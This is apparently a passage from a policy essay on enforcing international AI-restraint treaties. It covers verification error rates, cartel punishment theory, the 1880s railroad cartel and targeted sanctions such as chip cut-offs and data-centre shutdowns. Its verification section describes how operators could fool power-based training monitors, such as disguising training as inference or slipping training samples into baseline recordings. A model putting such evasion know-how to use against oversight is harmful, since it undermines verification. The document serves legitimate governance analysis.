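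The CTBTO also sets error targets for its human analysts. Saragiotis, Fernando and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise in which the reviewed bulletin had to contain at least 98% of the events in an independently produced list, and at most 4% of the bulletin's events could be missing from that list. These targets cover how well analysts find real events, but not how well they distinguish earthquakes from bombs.

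Earthquakes can be mistaken for nuclear tests, but they do not become more common when another state signs a test ban. False alarms about AI are also partly independent of membership, since satellites and spies will watch a state with large data centres whether or not it joins. If it stays out, inspectors have no right to visit and clear it of suspicion. Adding a member could therefore reduce the number of unresolved suspicions, even if it slightly increases the number of alarms.

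### Error rates in AI verification

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that most methods of automatic monitoring needed years of research, and that identifying what chips were doing from their power use would probably be difficult. They thought physical inspections could often make up for missing technology.

Later laboratory results have been better. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the electric current of AI chips in 930 five-second samples. His method distinguished training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy. He also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For three of them, a detector built without examples of that disguise still caught at least 99% of the training.

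In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) measured a false-alarm rate, which is different from accuracy. He trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work, so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short samples that contained prohibited training. To avoid alarms over a single odd sample, he required three flags among five consecutive samples before the monitor raised an alarm. The monitor then caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

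At that rate, one chip would produce about 1,000 false alarms a year. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single event, which is consistent with anything from about 25 to 5,500 a year. But even 25 is far above the 2% a year in the running example, and a large data centre has thousands of chips. Inspectors could use a result like this to decide where to look, but not as grounds for accusing a state. Kimpson also used only one chip and a small model, and the cheat he imagined did not adapt to evade this detector.

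His experiment also shows how correlated errors could arise. When he left idle time out of the recordings of permitted work, the monitor sounded an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Inspectors would soon notice that, but they might not notice if the operator secretly ran training during the recordings. In one test, adding 18 samples of training to 340 samples of permitted work stopped the monitor from detecting one form of hidden training and caused no extra false alarms. If inspectors used the same flawed procedure everywhere, they could miss the same kind of breach in every member state.

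A meter on a whole data centre would be less intrusive than a probe on each chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter that detects training by the rise and fall in power use about once a second. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still caught at least 87% of disguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, disguised training also needed 93% to 267% more computing power for the same result.

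A test with a 0.1% false alarm rate, repeated every day, would give each data centre a 31% chance of at least one false alarm a year. Together, 335 to 1,325 data centres would produce between 120 and 480 false alarms a year. These rates come from a model of a data centre with invented power data. Other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the detector, so an innocent operator doing such work could come under suspicion day after day.

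No published study has measured the false-alarm rate for a working data centre with many chips. Shih, Song and colleagues wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that verification methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

There is even less evidence on searches for hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. They do not report how often it would mistake a factory or a hospital for a data centre. They also estimate that about a million AI chips have no traceable owner. Those chips could be evidence of a secret programme or just of bad records, as could material missing from a nuclear plant's books.

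*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining satellite images with inspections of suspect sites, much as in the two-stage example. But no one has measured the error rate for that combination, for whistleblowers or for intelligence reports about AI, or how often inspectors would clear an innocent data centre. The example assumed they would do so 99% of the time. If the true figure were 90%, the chance of a false finding among 190 members would be about 32% a year instead of 4%.

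## Punishing every party when the cheater is unknown

If the members of a restraint agreement cannot tell who cheated, or cannot punish the suspect alone, their only remaining threat is to punish everyone. Some cartels have relied on this threat, and in theory it can keep every member honest even if nobody can ever identify a cheater.

### Price wars without cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled firms that sell identical products and agree to hold down their output. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but not its rivals' output. The price depends on total output and on demand, which varies randomly. If the price is 20% lower than expected, customers may have bought less or a rival may have sold more, and nobody can tell which.

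The firms therefore agree on a trigger price in advance. As long as the price stays above it, each firm produces only its share of the cartel's output. If the price falls below it, every firm raises its output to the ordinary competitive level for a fixed number of periods, then returns to colluding. A firm that overproduces earns more now, but it pushes the price down and so makes a price war more likely. If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the war well, the extra risk cancels out the extra profit and no firm cheats. Price wars still break out, because demand sometimes falls far enough to push the price below the trigger.

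Under the same scheme, two states would not have to end their agreement forever after one alarm. They could resume AI development for T − 1 years and then restrain again. If each state receives a payoff of 3 a year under restraint and 1 without it, its total expected benefit from the agreement is 2/(1 − δ + (δ − δ^T)F), where F is the yearly chance of a false alarm.

The earlier two-state case had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a 50% chance of detection and a δ of 0.9. Restraint would be worth 20 units to each state without false alarms, but only 13.8 if any alarm ended it permanently. Resuming development for four years after an alarm is enough to deter cheating, and restraint is then worth 17.3.

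Like the two governments in the earlier example, Green and Porter's firms know that every alarm is false and carry out the punishment anyway. No firm can gain by sitting out a price war, because a firm that holds back output while the others compete loses sales. But this only covers firms acting alone. If the firms could meet after a bad month and agree to skip the war, they would all be better off, and a firm that expected this would have less reason to limit its output. Governments meet all the time, so they might find it hard to convince each other that they would go through with a punishment they all knew to be a mistake.

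In Green and Porter's model, repeated price wars are part of how a successful cartel works, though economists had usually taken them as a sign that the cartel kept falling apart. Similarly, a few years of resumed AI development would not prove that a restraint agreement had failed.

Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, worked out the most that firms in this model could earn if all were treated alike, and how they could earn it. The best scheme uses only two levels of output. After each period, the firms follow either the best arrangement or the worst one they can sustain, a property called "bang-bang", and the prices they see during a punishment determine when it ends. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, extended the bang-bang property to a wider class of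 games.

Intermediate punishments are wasteful because a milder punishment must be used more often to deter the same cheating. The blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010) quotes Pearce's explanation that punishing more often means relying on evidence that is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad.

The two-state example works the same way. Under the stricter standard of evidence described earlier (a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of detection), the states must threaten ten years of resumed development to deter cheating. But false alarms are less frequent, and restraint is worth 18.9 units instead of 17.3. In theory, then, punishments should be rare and harsh. This is uncomfortable for AI because a single false alarm would lead to a decade of unrestrained development.

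### The railroad cartel of the 1880s

The best-known test of the theory uses the Joint Executive Committee, a legal cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. It had three members at first and later as many as five. *Dynamic Competition* (Ellison, 2022), a lecture on the evidence, explains that the cartel's organiser, Albert Fink, collected detailed data on each railroad's shipments. The members therefore knew how much each railroad carried, but they couldn't see secret discounts.

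Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, analysed the railroads' weekly prices and shipments between 1880 and 1886. He rejected the hypothesis that costs and demand alone explained the price changes, without switching between collusion and price war. The average rate was about 28 cents per hundred pounds when the railroads cooperated and 16 cents during price wars. In the first war, the official rate fell from 35 cents to 16 in about a week.

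Porter estimated that price wars took up 82 of the 328 weeks, or 25%. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, compared this with an 1893 government report, which implies 23%, and with reports from the time of the price wars, which imply 38%.

So the cartel alternated between high and low prices, as the theory predicts, but that doesn't show that suspicious evidence set off the price wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for the triggers. He found that if the railroads were cooperating one week, there was about a 97% chance they would still be cooperating the next. If they were at war, the chance of peace the next week was only about 7%, which implies that wars lasted about 14 weeks on average.

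Price wars were somewhat more likely after one railroad gained an unusually large share of the traffic, or after unexpected changes in demand. But these effects were only marginally significant and too weak to deter cheating. According to Ellison, a railroad that cheated to gain 10% more of the market would have raised the chance of a war by only a few percentage points. He also found some signs of secret price cuts. Perhaps Fink was too slow to start price wars, or the real trigger was something Ellison didn't measure. It is hard to tell with only eight to 11 wars in the data.

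Mariuzzo and Walsh added data on New York grain prices and found that unexpected shocks to those prices, rather than unusual market shares, set off the unstable periods. This fits Green and Porter's model well, since an outside shock hit every railroad and a price war followed without an obvious culprit.

Price wars can also have causes other than suspected cheating. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, concluded from a survey of cartel research that they often result from bargaining problems when conditions change. This may explain some of the railroads' price wars. A new competitor, the Chicago and Atlantic, entered in mid-1883, and 45 of the 82 weeks of price war fell in 1884 and 1885, but another 26 fell in 1881, before it arrived. The railroad evidence moderately supports the idea that a small group can survive repeated collective punishment, but it comes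 from one cartel of three to five members, so it cannot show what would happen to a group of 30.

### More members, weaker deterrence

We can see the effect of the number of members in the earlier agreement, where each compliant state has a 2% chance of a false alarm every year and inspectors detect 83% of breaches. If the members cannot punish one state alone, any alarm permanently ends restraint for all of them.

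| Members | Chance of collapse in a year if all comply | Chance if one state cheats | Increase, in percentage points | Largest gain from cheating that the threat deters, at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 83% | 79 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 18% | 86% | 67 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 45% | 90% | 45 | 1.6 |
| 190 | 98% | 99.6% | 2 | 0.03 |

The actual gain from cheating in the example is 2 units, so the threat works for two or ten members and fails for 30 or 190.

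False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. A state deciding whether to cheat compares the likely results of cheating and complying. With 190 members, a false alarm will almost certainly end the agreement this year anyway, so the state's own compliance hardly affects whether it survives. A large agreement is also worth less to preserve, because a false alarm is likely to end it sooner than it would a small one.

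For the payoffs in this example, δ must be at least 1/(1 + C − 2F), where F is the chance of collapse if everyone complies and C is the chance if one state cheats. The threshold is 0.57 for two members and 0.67 for ten. If C is no more than twice F, no amount of patience is enough, and this point is reached at 30 members.

Making the punishment temporary helps, but only in agreements where the permanent threat already deterred cheating. With ten members and a δ of 0.9, three years of resumed development after each alarm would be enough. Members would limit development for about five and a half years on average, resume it for three, and start again. They would keep to the limits in about 65% of all years, compared with 93% for two members. Two members would need only two years of punishment per alarm. With 30 members, no length of punishment would deter cheating.

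### Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem

Size alone doesn't cause this problem. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, give an example in which players choose whether to cooperate and then learn only whether at least one of them defected. If that signal is always right, threatening to end cooperation for everyone works as well for 5,000 players as for five, because any defection is certain to trigger the punishment. But if each player also has a small chance of defecting by accident, someone in a large group will do so almost every time. The signal then nearly always shows a defection, and one deliberate defection rarely changes it.

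A large group can do better by tolerating a few bad outcomes and punishing everyone only when the number exceeds a threshold. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this kind of test is the best form of collective punishment in their setting. The table applies it to the running example, using the threshold that requires the least patience.

| Members | Alarms in one year that end restraint | Lowest δ that deters cheating |
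|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 190 | 9 | 0.996 |

If members wait for a second alarm before punishing, the agreement survives with 30 members, but with 190 it survives only if governments are implausibly patient. A government with a discount factor (δ) of 0.996 would value a benefit a century away at about 70% of the same benefit today.

With 190 compliant members, nine or more false alarms occur in only 1.5% of years, so the agreement rarely collapses by mistake. But a cheater's own alarm makes a difference only if exactly eight other states also set off alarms, which happens about 2% of the time. In most years far fewer do, so the cheater goes unpunished.

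Sugaya and Wolitzky proved that this problem becomes extreme in large groups. One measure of patience is 1/(1 − δ), the present value of receiving one unit every year forever, which is 10 for a δ of 0.9 and 100 for a δ of 0.99. If each player's outcome is subject to independent noise and all players' future payoffs rise and fall together, the threat of collective punishment has almost no effect unless this measure grows roughly exponentially with the number of players. In the table, the measure rises from 2.3 for two members to about 280 for 190 members.

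The proof compares how often one player is decisive with how often the group punishes everyone by mistake. Suppose each of N players has a chance π of a bad outcome despite cooperating. For large N, the number of good outcomes follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √(π(1 − π)N). If the threshold is z standard deviations below the average, the chance that one player is decisive is about φ(z)/√(π(1 − π)N), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

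Two conditions have to hold:

- The chance of being decisive times the size of the punishment must be at least as large as the gain from cheating.
- The chance of a mistaken punishment times its size must not be larger than the total range of payoffs in one period.

Dividing one condition by the other shows that z must grow at least in proportion to √N. The threshold must therefore move further from the average as N grows, or mistaken punishments will do too much harm. But the height of a bell curve shrinks with e^(−z²/2), so the chance of being decisive falls exponentially with N, and the punishment must grow exponentially to compensate. Since the worst a group can do is end all future cooperation, players must care an enormous amount about the distant future.

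Conversely, collective punishment can sustain cooperation in a group of any size if accidents are rare enough and players are patient enough, though the patience required grows slightly faster than exponentially with group size. The group could punish only when every player has a bad outcome, which in the running example with ten members would happen by mistake about once in 10^17 years. This result shows that the theorem cannot be made much stronger, but it offers little practical hope.

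### How far the theorem applies to states

The theorem describes what happens as groups become very large, so it doesn't rule out collective punishment among five or ten states. In the running example, ten states need a δ of only 0.67. But collective punishment can fail even with two parties. *Collusion under monitoring sales* studies a class of games with two identical firms that see each other's sales but not each other's prices. In these games, punishments that hit both firms equally cannot sustain any collusion, although collusion is possible if a firm that sells too much compensates the other.

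The result also depends on the kind of noise. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume that every outcome has some minimum probability whatever a player does, so an innocent player produces even the most damning evidence with at least that probability. The bell-curve scores used earlier to set the false-alarm rate break this assumption, because inspectors can always raise the cut-off to make false alarms rarer. With the strict cut-off worked out earlier for 190 members, inspectors would catch only 30% of breaches, but a rule that any alarm ends restraint would deter cheating at a δ of 0.80, far below the 0.996 in the table.

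A large AI agreement could use that escape if its false alarms came mainly from random measurement errors, since a higher cut-off can remove most of those. A higher cut-off would not help if a company trained a forbidden model without its government's knowledge, because the training run would be real and the evidence could be excellent. If such incidents happened in 2% of countries each year, and other members couldn't distinguish them from deliberate cheating, the theorem would be a serious argument against collective punishment in a large agreement.

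Independence is another strong assumption, and Sugaya and Wolitzky leave open whether their results hold without it. Correlated errors could make collective punishment easier. If false alarms always came from a software fault affecting every member at once, an alarm in just one country would be a sure sign of cheating.

The theorem also concerns the average player's temptation, so a few players could still face strong incentives. In one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a single seller is tempted to supply poor goods to many buyers. The buyers have no reason to cheat, so watching the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. If only five of 190 states could gain much by secretly developing AI, the members could ignore alarms about the other 185. The required δ would then be about 0.61.

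### Who suffers when development resumes

The firms in Green and Porter's model use price wars because they control only their output, so they couldn't isolate a cheater even if they all suspected the same firm. Governments have other tools, such as chip controls, and Sugaya and Wolitzky find that in large groups, targeted punishment requires far less patience than punishing everyone. But in any agreement where each state restrains itself only if the others do, the built-in response to cheating is to resume AI development, which is hard to aim at one state.

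Suppose states A, B and C are holding back AI development, and A resumes because it suspects B of cheating. A's new models put C at a disadvantage as well. If C's payoffs are like those in the two-state game, C does better by resuming too, even if it thinks B is innocent.

A and C could reduce this problem by sharing their new models with each other but not with B. The competitive harm would then fall mainly on B. But if frontier AI could cause a global disaster, resumed development by A would still endanger C, A's own citizens and countries that never joined the agreement. The more states limit AI for the sake of safety, rather than just to avoid falling behind, the more resumed development is inherently a collective punishment.

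The safety harm also makes the threat less credible. A firm in a price war does best by competing, so its rivals can expect it to fight. But a government that thought more AI development might kill its citizens could prefer to keep its limits after others had dropped theirs. The governments most afraid of AI would be the least willing to carry out the punishment, and they are probably also the least tempted to cheat. A government that dismissed the danger would be more tempted to cheat, and it would fear the punishment only because it might lose the race that followed.

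The railroads could raise their rates again after a few months and be roughly where they started, but states would keep what they learned while development was unrestrained. In the ten-member example, false alarms would lead states to develop AI without limits in about 35% of years. If progress continued at full speed in those years and stopped in the others, the agreement would only roughly triple the time until a dangerous capability arrived.

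Members could instead respond to an alarm by raising everyone's training cap by a fixed amount, enough to cancel any lead the cheater might have gained. This would still affect everyone but would leave most of the restraint in place. However, members would have to use this response more often and on weaker evidence, which is the problem Pearce identified with mild punishments. Since they could not easily reverse each increase, a series of false alarms would gradually raise the cap until it no longer limited anything.

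## Punishing only the suspected state

If any member could have set off an alarm, the states can't tell which one to punish. If the evidence points to one state, even unreliably, the others can punish it and keep their own limits in place.

### Evidence that tells members apart

In *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, Wolitzky (2024) gives an example with two partners who each choose to work or shirk. If both work, each gets 2. If only one shirks, the shirker gets 3 and the other loses 1. If both shirk, each gets 0. Neither can see the other's effort, only whether their joint project goes well.

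Suppose the project goes well with probability p = 0.9 if both partners work and q = 0.5 if one shirks. If they respond to bad results by both shirking, each can average at most 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q), which is 1.75 here, however patient they are. More patient partners can punish less often, but each punishment then hurts them more. Making one partner compensate the other after a bad result doesn't help, because the partner who would receive the money then has a reason to ruin the project.

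Suppose instead that each partner's work produces its own visible result, with the same error rates, and anyone with a bad result pays the other 2.5. Shirking raises the chance of paying from 10% to 50%, which costs the shirker 1 on average and cancels the gain. Honest partners pay and receive equal amounts on average, so both get the full 2. Unlike a spell of mutual shirking, the payment doesn't destroy value, because one partner receives what the other pays.

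Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) proved a general version of this result in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*. Their central condition is that cheating by one player must never produce the same probabilities of public outcomes as cheating by another. When this condition holds, sufficiently patient players can come close to full cooperation despite noisy evidence.

When two states each choose between restraining and developing, this condition requires at least three possible public outcomes, such as "no sign of a breach", "A looks guilty" and "B looks guilty". An alarm that either goes off or stays silent has only two outcomes, so it fails the condition however reliable it is.

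### Fining one state in the running example

In the running example, each alarm already identifies one suspected state. If members punish only that state, a breach raises the culprit's risk of punishment by 81 percentage points, from 2% to 83% a year, whether there are two members or 190. If any alarm instead ends restraint for everyone, a breach raises the risk of collapse by 79 points with two members but only 2 points with 190.

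Cheating gains a state 2 units, so a fine of 2/0.81, or about 2.5 units, is enough to deter it. Suppose the other members share the fine, and restraint ends for everyone if the accused state refuses to pay. Ending restraint punishes every member, but a measurement error cannot trigger it because a refusal is public and unmistakable. An accused state will pay if the fine is smaller than its loss from the agreement ending, which requires a discount factor (δ) of about 0.55. The table compares this system of fines with collective punishment at its most effective.

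| Members | Lowest δ, everyone punished | Lowest δ, only the suspect fined | Wrongful fines a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| 190 | 0.996 | 0.55 | 3.8 |

With 190 compliant members, there would be about four wrongful fines a year, but each would fall on one state while the other 189 carried on. A given state would pay one every 50 years on average. If, instead of fines, members used sanctions that nobody profits from, wrongful punishment would waste about 2.5% of the agreement's benefits, again however many members it has. The follow-up inspections described earlier would reduce wrongful fines to about one every 26 years.

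These figures apply when inspectors always know whose breach they have found. Suppose in a two-state agreement they name the wrong state 40% of the time. A cheater that sets off an alarm then pays the fine 60% of the time and receives it 40% of the time, so it loses only a fifth of the fine on average. The fine must be five times as large, about 12 units, and δ must be at least 0.86. If inspectors are right only half the time, no fine is large enough.

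Fines also give the other members a reason to want a conviction, since they share the money. Members that impose sanctions usually lose something too, so they have a reason to avoid a conviction.

### How much evidence a large group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky measure a group's evidence by its channel capacity, C, the most that a signal can reduce uncertainty, on average, about what happened in each member's case. In a group of 190 members, one yes-or-no alarm for the whole group provides at most one bit of information, so the information per member, C/N, is at most 1/190 of a bit. A separate yes-or-no result for each member can provide up to 190 bits, or one bit per member.

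Their first result is that cooperation is impossible when C/N is small relative to the discount rate, 1 − δ. The average player then behaves almost as if the future did not matter. No system of rewards and punishments can deter an average gain from cheating above K√(δC/((1 − δ)N)), where K depends on the noise and the range of payoffs. If membership grows a hundredfold while C stays fixed, this limit falls to a tenth.

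The reason is that a state's choice can affect the signal only through what happens in that state. The signal therefore cannot carry more information about the choice than about what happens in the state. If accidents in different states are independent, the amounts of information the signal carries about each state add up to at most C. With one bit spread over 190 states, no punishment based on the signal can depend much on what the average state did. A market price has this weakness, as would an estimate of the total electricity that AI chips use worldwide. The limit applies even if each member sees different evidence.

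Separate evidence solves the problem because C then grows with the number of members. With δ = 0.9 and 190 members, (1 − δ)N/C is at least 19 with a single alarm, but with separate alarms it can be as low as 0.1 and stay there as more states join.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also show that random audits nearly suffice when there is enough information per member. In each period, every member has about a C/N chance of being audited, and the audit publicly reveals that member's individual result. Cooperation is then possible if (1 − δ)N log(N)/C is small enough. The two conditions differ only by a factor of log(N), which is about 5 for 190 members and 9 for 7,000.

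That extra factor comes from runs of bad luck. The proof gives each player rewards and penalties based only on its own results, but there is a limit to what the group can impose on any player. The larger the group, the more likely it is that some innocent player will reach that limit. The group then has no way to motivate that player, and everyone's behaviour has to change for a while. In the running example, about three of the 190 compliant states would have two or more false alarms within ten years.

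Suppose inspectors can check only 19 of the 190 states each year, and pick them at random after the states have made their choices. A breach then raises the risk of a fine by 8.1 percentage points, so the fine must be about 25 units and δ must be at least 0.93. This still requires much less patience than collective punishment does when inspectors check every state. But 25 units is more than twelve years of the agreement's benefits, and a government that knew it was innocent might leave instead of paying.

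Large groups sometimes work this way. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90% of Canadian output. The federation monitors each member's sales. If a producer breaks the rules, the federation can have their sugar shack searched and their syrup impounded. The producer can also face fines, legal action and finally the loss of the farm. Fear of a price war does not seem to be the reason producers obey.

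The federation shows that thousands of members can keep an agreement, but it has government approval, and courts help enforce its rules. States limiting AI would have to collect fines from each other.

Inspectors can also focus on the few states that could gain by secretly developing a frontier model. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's example of one tempted seller and many buyers, a single yes-or-no signal about the seller is enough to sustain cooperation at a discount factor δ of about 0.52, if each player acts by mistake 2% of the time.

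### Cutting off chips and equipment

The analysis so far assumes that a fine ends the cheating, but a punished state might continue. If a sanction reduces its payoff by less than the 2 units a year it gains by developing alone, it is still better off cheating than complying. Collective punishment removes that advantage because the other states resume development too. If they keep to the limits instead, their punishment must either stop the cheater's programme or take away more each year than its lead is worth.

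Cutting off a state's chip supply could do some of both. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members could normally buy AI chips from each other under supervision, while non-members would normally get none. Purchases of chip-making equipment would need the consensus of an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China. If the council found a breach, it could require the state responsible to give up AI hardware.

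Very few suppliers would have to take part. As Scher and colleagues note, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced processors in them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce those processors. Two or three companies dominate the production of specialised memory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea as producers whose cooperation American export controls rely on.

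The number of enforcers would therefore stay about the same whether the agreement had ten members or 190. A key supplier would also find it hard to free-ride, that is, to leave enforcement to others and still benefit. If the Netherlands let ASML keep selling to the suspect, no other country could make up for it. The bigger danger is that one of these governments refuses to enforce, because its own companies would bear much of the cost.

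A cut-off also works slowly, because the suspected state would keep the AI chips it already had, and these typically last a few years. Losing access to chip-making equipment does more lasting damage, but neither measure stops a training run already under way.

Recent American enforcement has been hesitant. In 2024, the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). American officials suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws. Nvidia put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Bessent said in November 2026 that four government agencies had favoured blacklisting the company, but the Commerce Department, the lead agency, had not done so. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary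 might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

Washington also left a broader rule unenforced. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department said in early 2025 it would drop a Biden-era limit on global chip sales, but did not replace it until November 2026. Meanwhile, billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips went to data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

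This is better evidence of reluctance than of free-riding, since Washington could not leave others to enforce its rules. It had a strong interest in denying chips to China but still hesitated when enforcement threatened the wider relationship. Governments also seem to disagree over how to share the burden. US senators have proposed compelling the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil but exempts American companies' data centres there, so more of the burden falls on foreign operators.

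### Withholding benefits and trade

Members could also lose benefits the agreement gave them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model, under which violators can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer computing time or approved models and withdraw them after a breach. This would cost the enforcers very little. A supplier that stops providing free computing time saves money, so it has no reason to leave enforcement to others.

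This punishment works best on states whose cheating would matter least. The United States and China would probably supply most of the benefits, so the other members could not threaten to withhold them from either country. A country that depends on donated computing time is unlikely to be close to building a frontier model. The threat might still matter to a country whose data centres rent computing power to a cheater abroad.

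Trade sanctions can hurt a state that has its own chips, but they spread the costs over many enforcers. Suppose the other members supply equal shares of the suspect's imports, and one of them quietly keeps trading. That member weakens the embargo by a ninth if the agreement has ten members, but by only about half a percent if it has 190. The member can also take over business that honest members have given up. Free-riding on trade sanctions therefore gets worse as the agreement grows, unlike free-riding on chip cut-offs. Narrow measures, such as the ozone treaty's limits on trade in certain chemicals, require less from each enforcer.

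Wrongful accusations make this worse, because each government would often give up trade to punish a country it had good reason to think was complying.

A large state can also retaliate when it is punished. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that after the new chip rule came out in November, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington enforced it. A week later, Beijing extended a pause on its export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics. According to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Beijing was waiting to see how Washington enforced the rule and keeping open the option to retaliate.

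Washington is also holding back a threat. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department extended its suspension of the 50% Affiliates Rule until 10 January 2027. The rule applies export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms.

Both governments can therefore keep a painful trade measure in reserve during a truce, as targeted deterrence requires. But their truce covers trade, and neither has had to punish the other for breaking an AI limit. In a large agreement, any member that sanctioned China would risk retaliation, while all the members would benefit from the deterrence, so smaller members would have good reason to wait for Washington to act.

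### Closing particular data centres

Closing a facility is the most precise response when inspectors know where a breach took place. It stops the suspicious work directly, and a false alarm costs one operator and its customers some business instead of cutting off a whole country. Other members lose almost nothing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, if inspectors could not rule out prohibited work on a set of chips, the chips would have to be switched off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

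Someone still has to switch off the chips. A government will probably do so if a company has trained a forbidden model without its knowledge, but not if the government ordered the training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests technical measures, such as revoking licences that chips need to operate or making chips deactivate themselves when they exceed a limit. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a stronger arrangement from earlier proposals, in which members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any member can halt another's development by withholding its key.

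With such keys, free-riding would hardly matter, because one willing enforcer would be enough. But that enforcer could also act on a mistaken or malicious accusation, and a rival could shut down data centres in the middle of an unrelated crisis. Members could require several key-holders to agree before a shutdown, but then they would again have to find enough governments willing to act. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the most secure versions of such chip mechanisms still needed two to five years of development.

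Hardware that only verifies compliance would not be enough to confine punishment to the violator. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement in which chips let states prove their compliance but do not enforce it. If one state stopped complying, the others would probably retaliate partly by no longer complying themselves, which would punish every state even though the evidence identified a single violator.

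If a government refused to close a site, Scher and colleagues would allow members to sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware as a last resort, and would ask the other members not to retaliate. They cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but an attack on a data centre in the United States or China would risk a war between nuclear powers.

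### When the suspect is the United States or China

Finke considers an agreement between China and the NATO states in which no member can switch off another's chips. He concludes that the great powers would face only minor material penalties for a breach and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Even that incentive would depend on how much they still gained from trade with other countries, which he considers uncertain.

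Chip suppliers could in principle hurt the United States badly, since its companies depend on TSMC and ASML. But Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for their security and seem unlikely to cut it off over a disputed inspection. China is a more likely target, but it already faces many of the restrictions that suppliers could impose and is building its own supply chain.

The proposed procedures also favour the United States and China. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, inspecting a suspected site would need the consensus of the executive council, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. Each would also run its own verification effort, and any member could act alone on credible evidence. Smaller states would therefore face a common procedure, while the United States and China would mostly have to deter each other.

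The running example suggests this may be tolerable. Suppose members can fine 188 of the 190 states, but an alarm about the United States or China ends restraint for everyone. If all comply, the chance of a mistaken collapse is 4% a year, the same as in an agreement between those two alone. The required δ is about 0.58, compared with 0.996 when all 190 states depend on collective punishment. Adding small states barely increases the risk of collapse if members can punish them.

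Protection by a great power could undermine that condition. If Washington or Beijing shielded an ally from sanctions, an alarm about that ally could also end the agreement. If ten states could not be punished, the chance of a mistaken collapse would return to 18% a year.

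## Shared monitoring bodies and disagreement over who cheated

Fining or sanctioning one state only works if the members agree on which state cheated. In the running example they always agree, because the alarms are public. But much real evidence would be private, coming from each government's own satellites, intercepted messages and informants. One government could be sure that a rival had cheated while another, just as competent, had no reason to suspect anything.

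### When each state acts on its own evidence

Suppose five states have agreed to limit AI development, and four of them watch the fifth, which is complying. If each of the four has a 2% chance a year of mistakenly seeing a breach, the chance that at least one does is about 8%. If all five watch each other, each state watches four others, which makes 20 pairs. With N members there are N(N − 1) pairs, so the number of mistakes grows roughly with the square of the number of members.

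| Members | Chance of a false alarm in a year, shared evidence | Chance if each state relies on its own |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 33% |
| 10 | 18% | 84% |

The figures in the last column are too pessimistic because few governments can watch data centres abroad. If only three of the ten members had capable intelligence services, the chance would be 42%.

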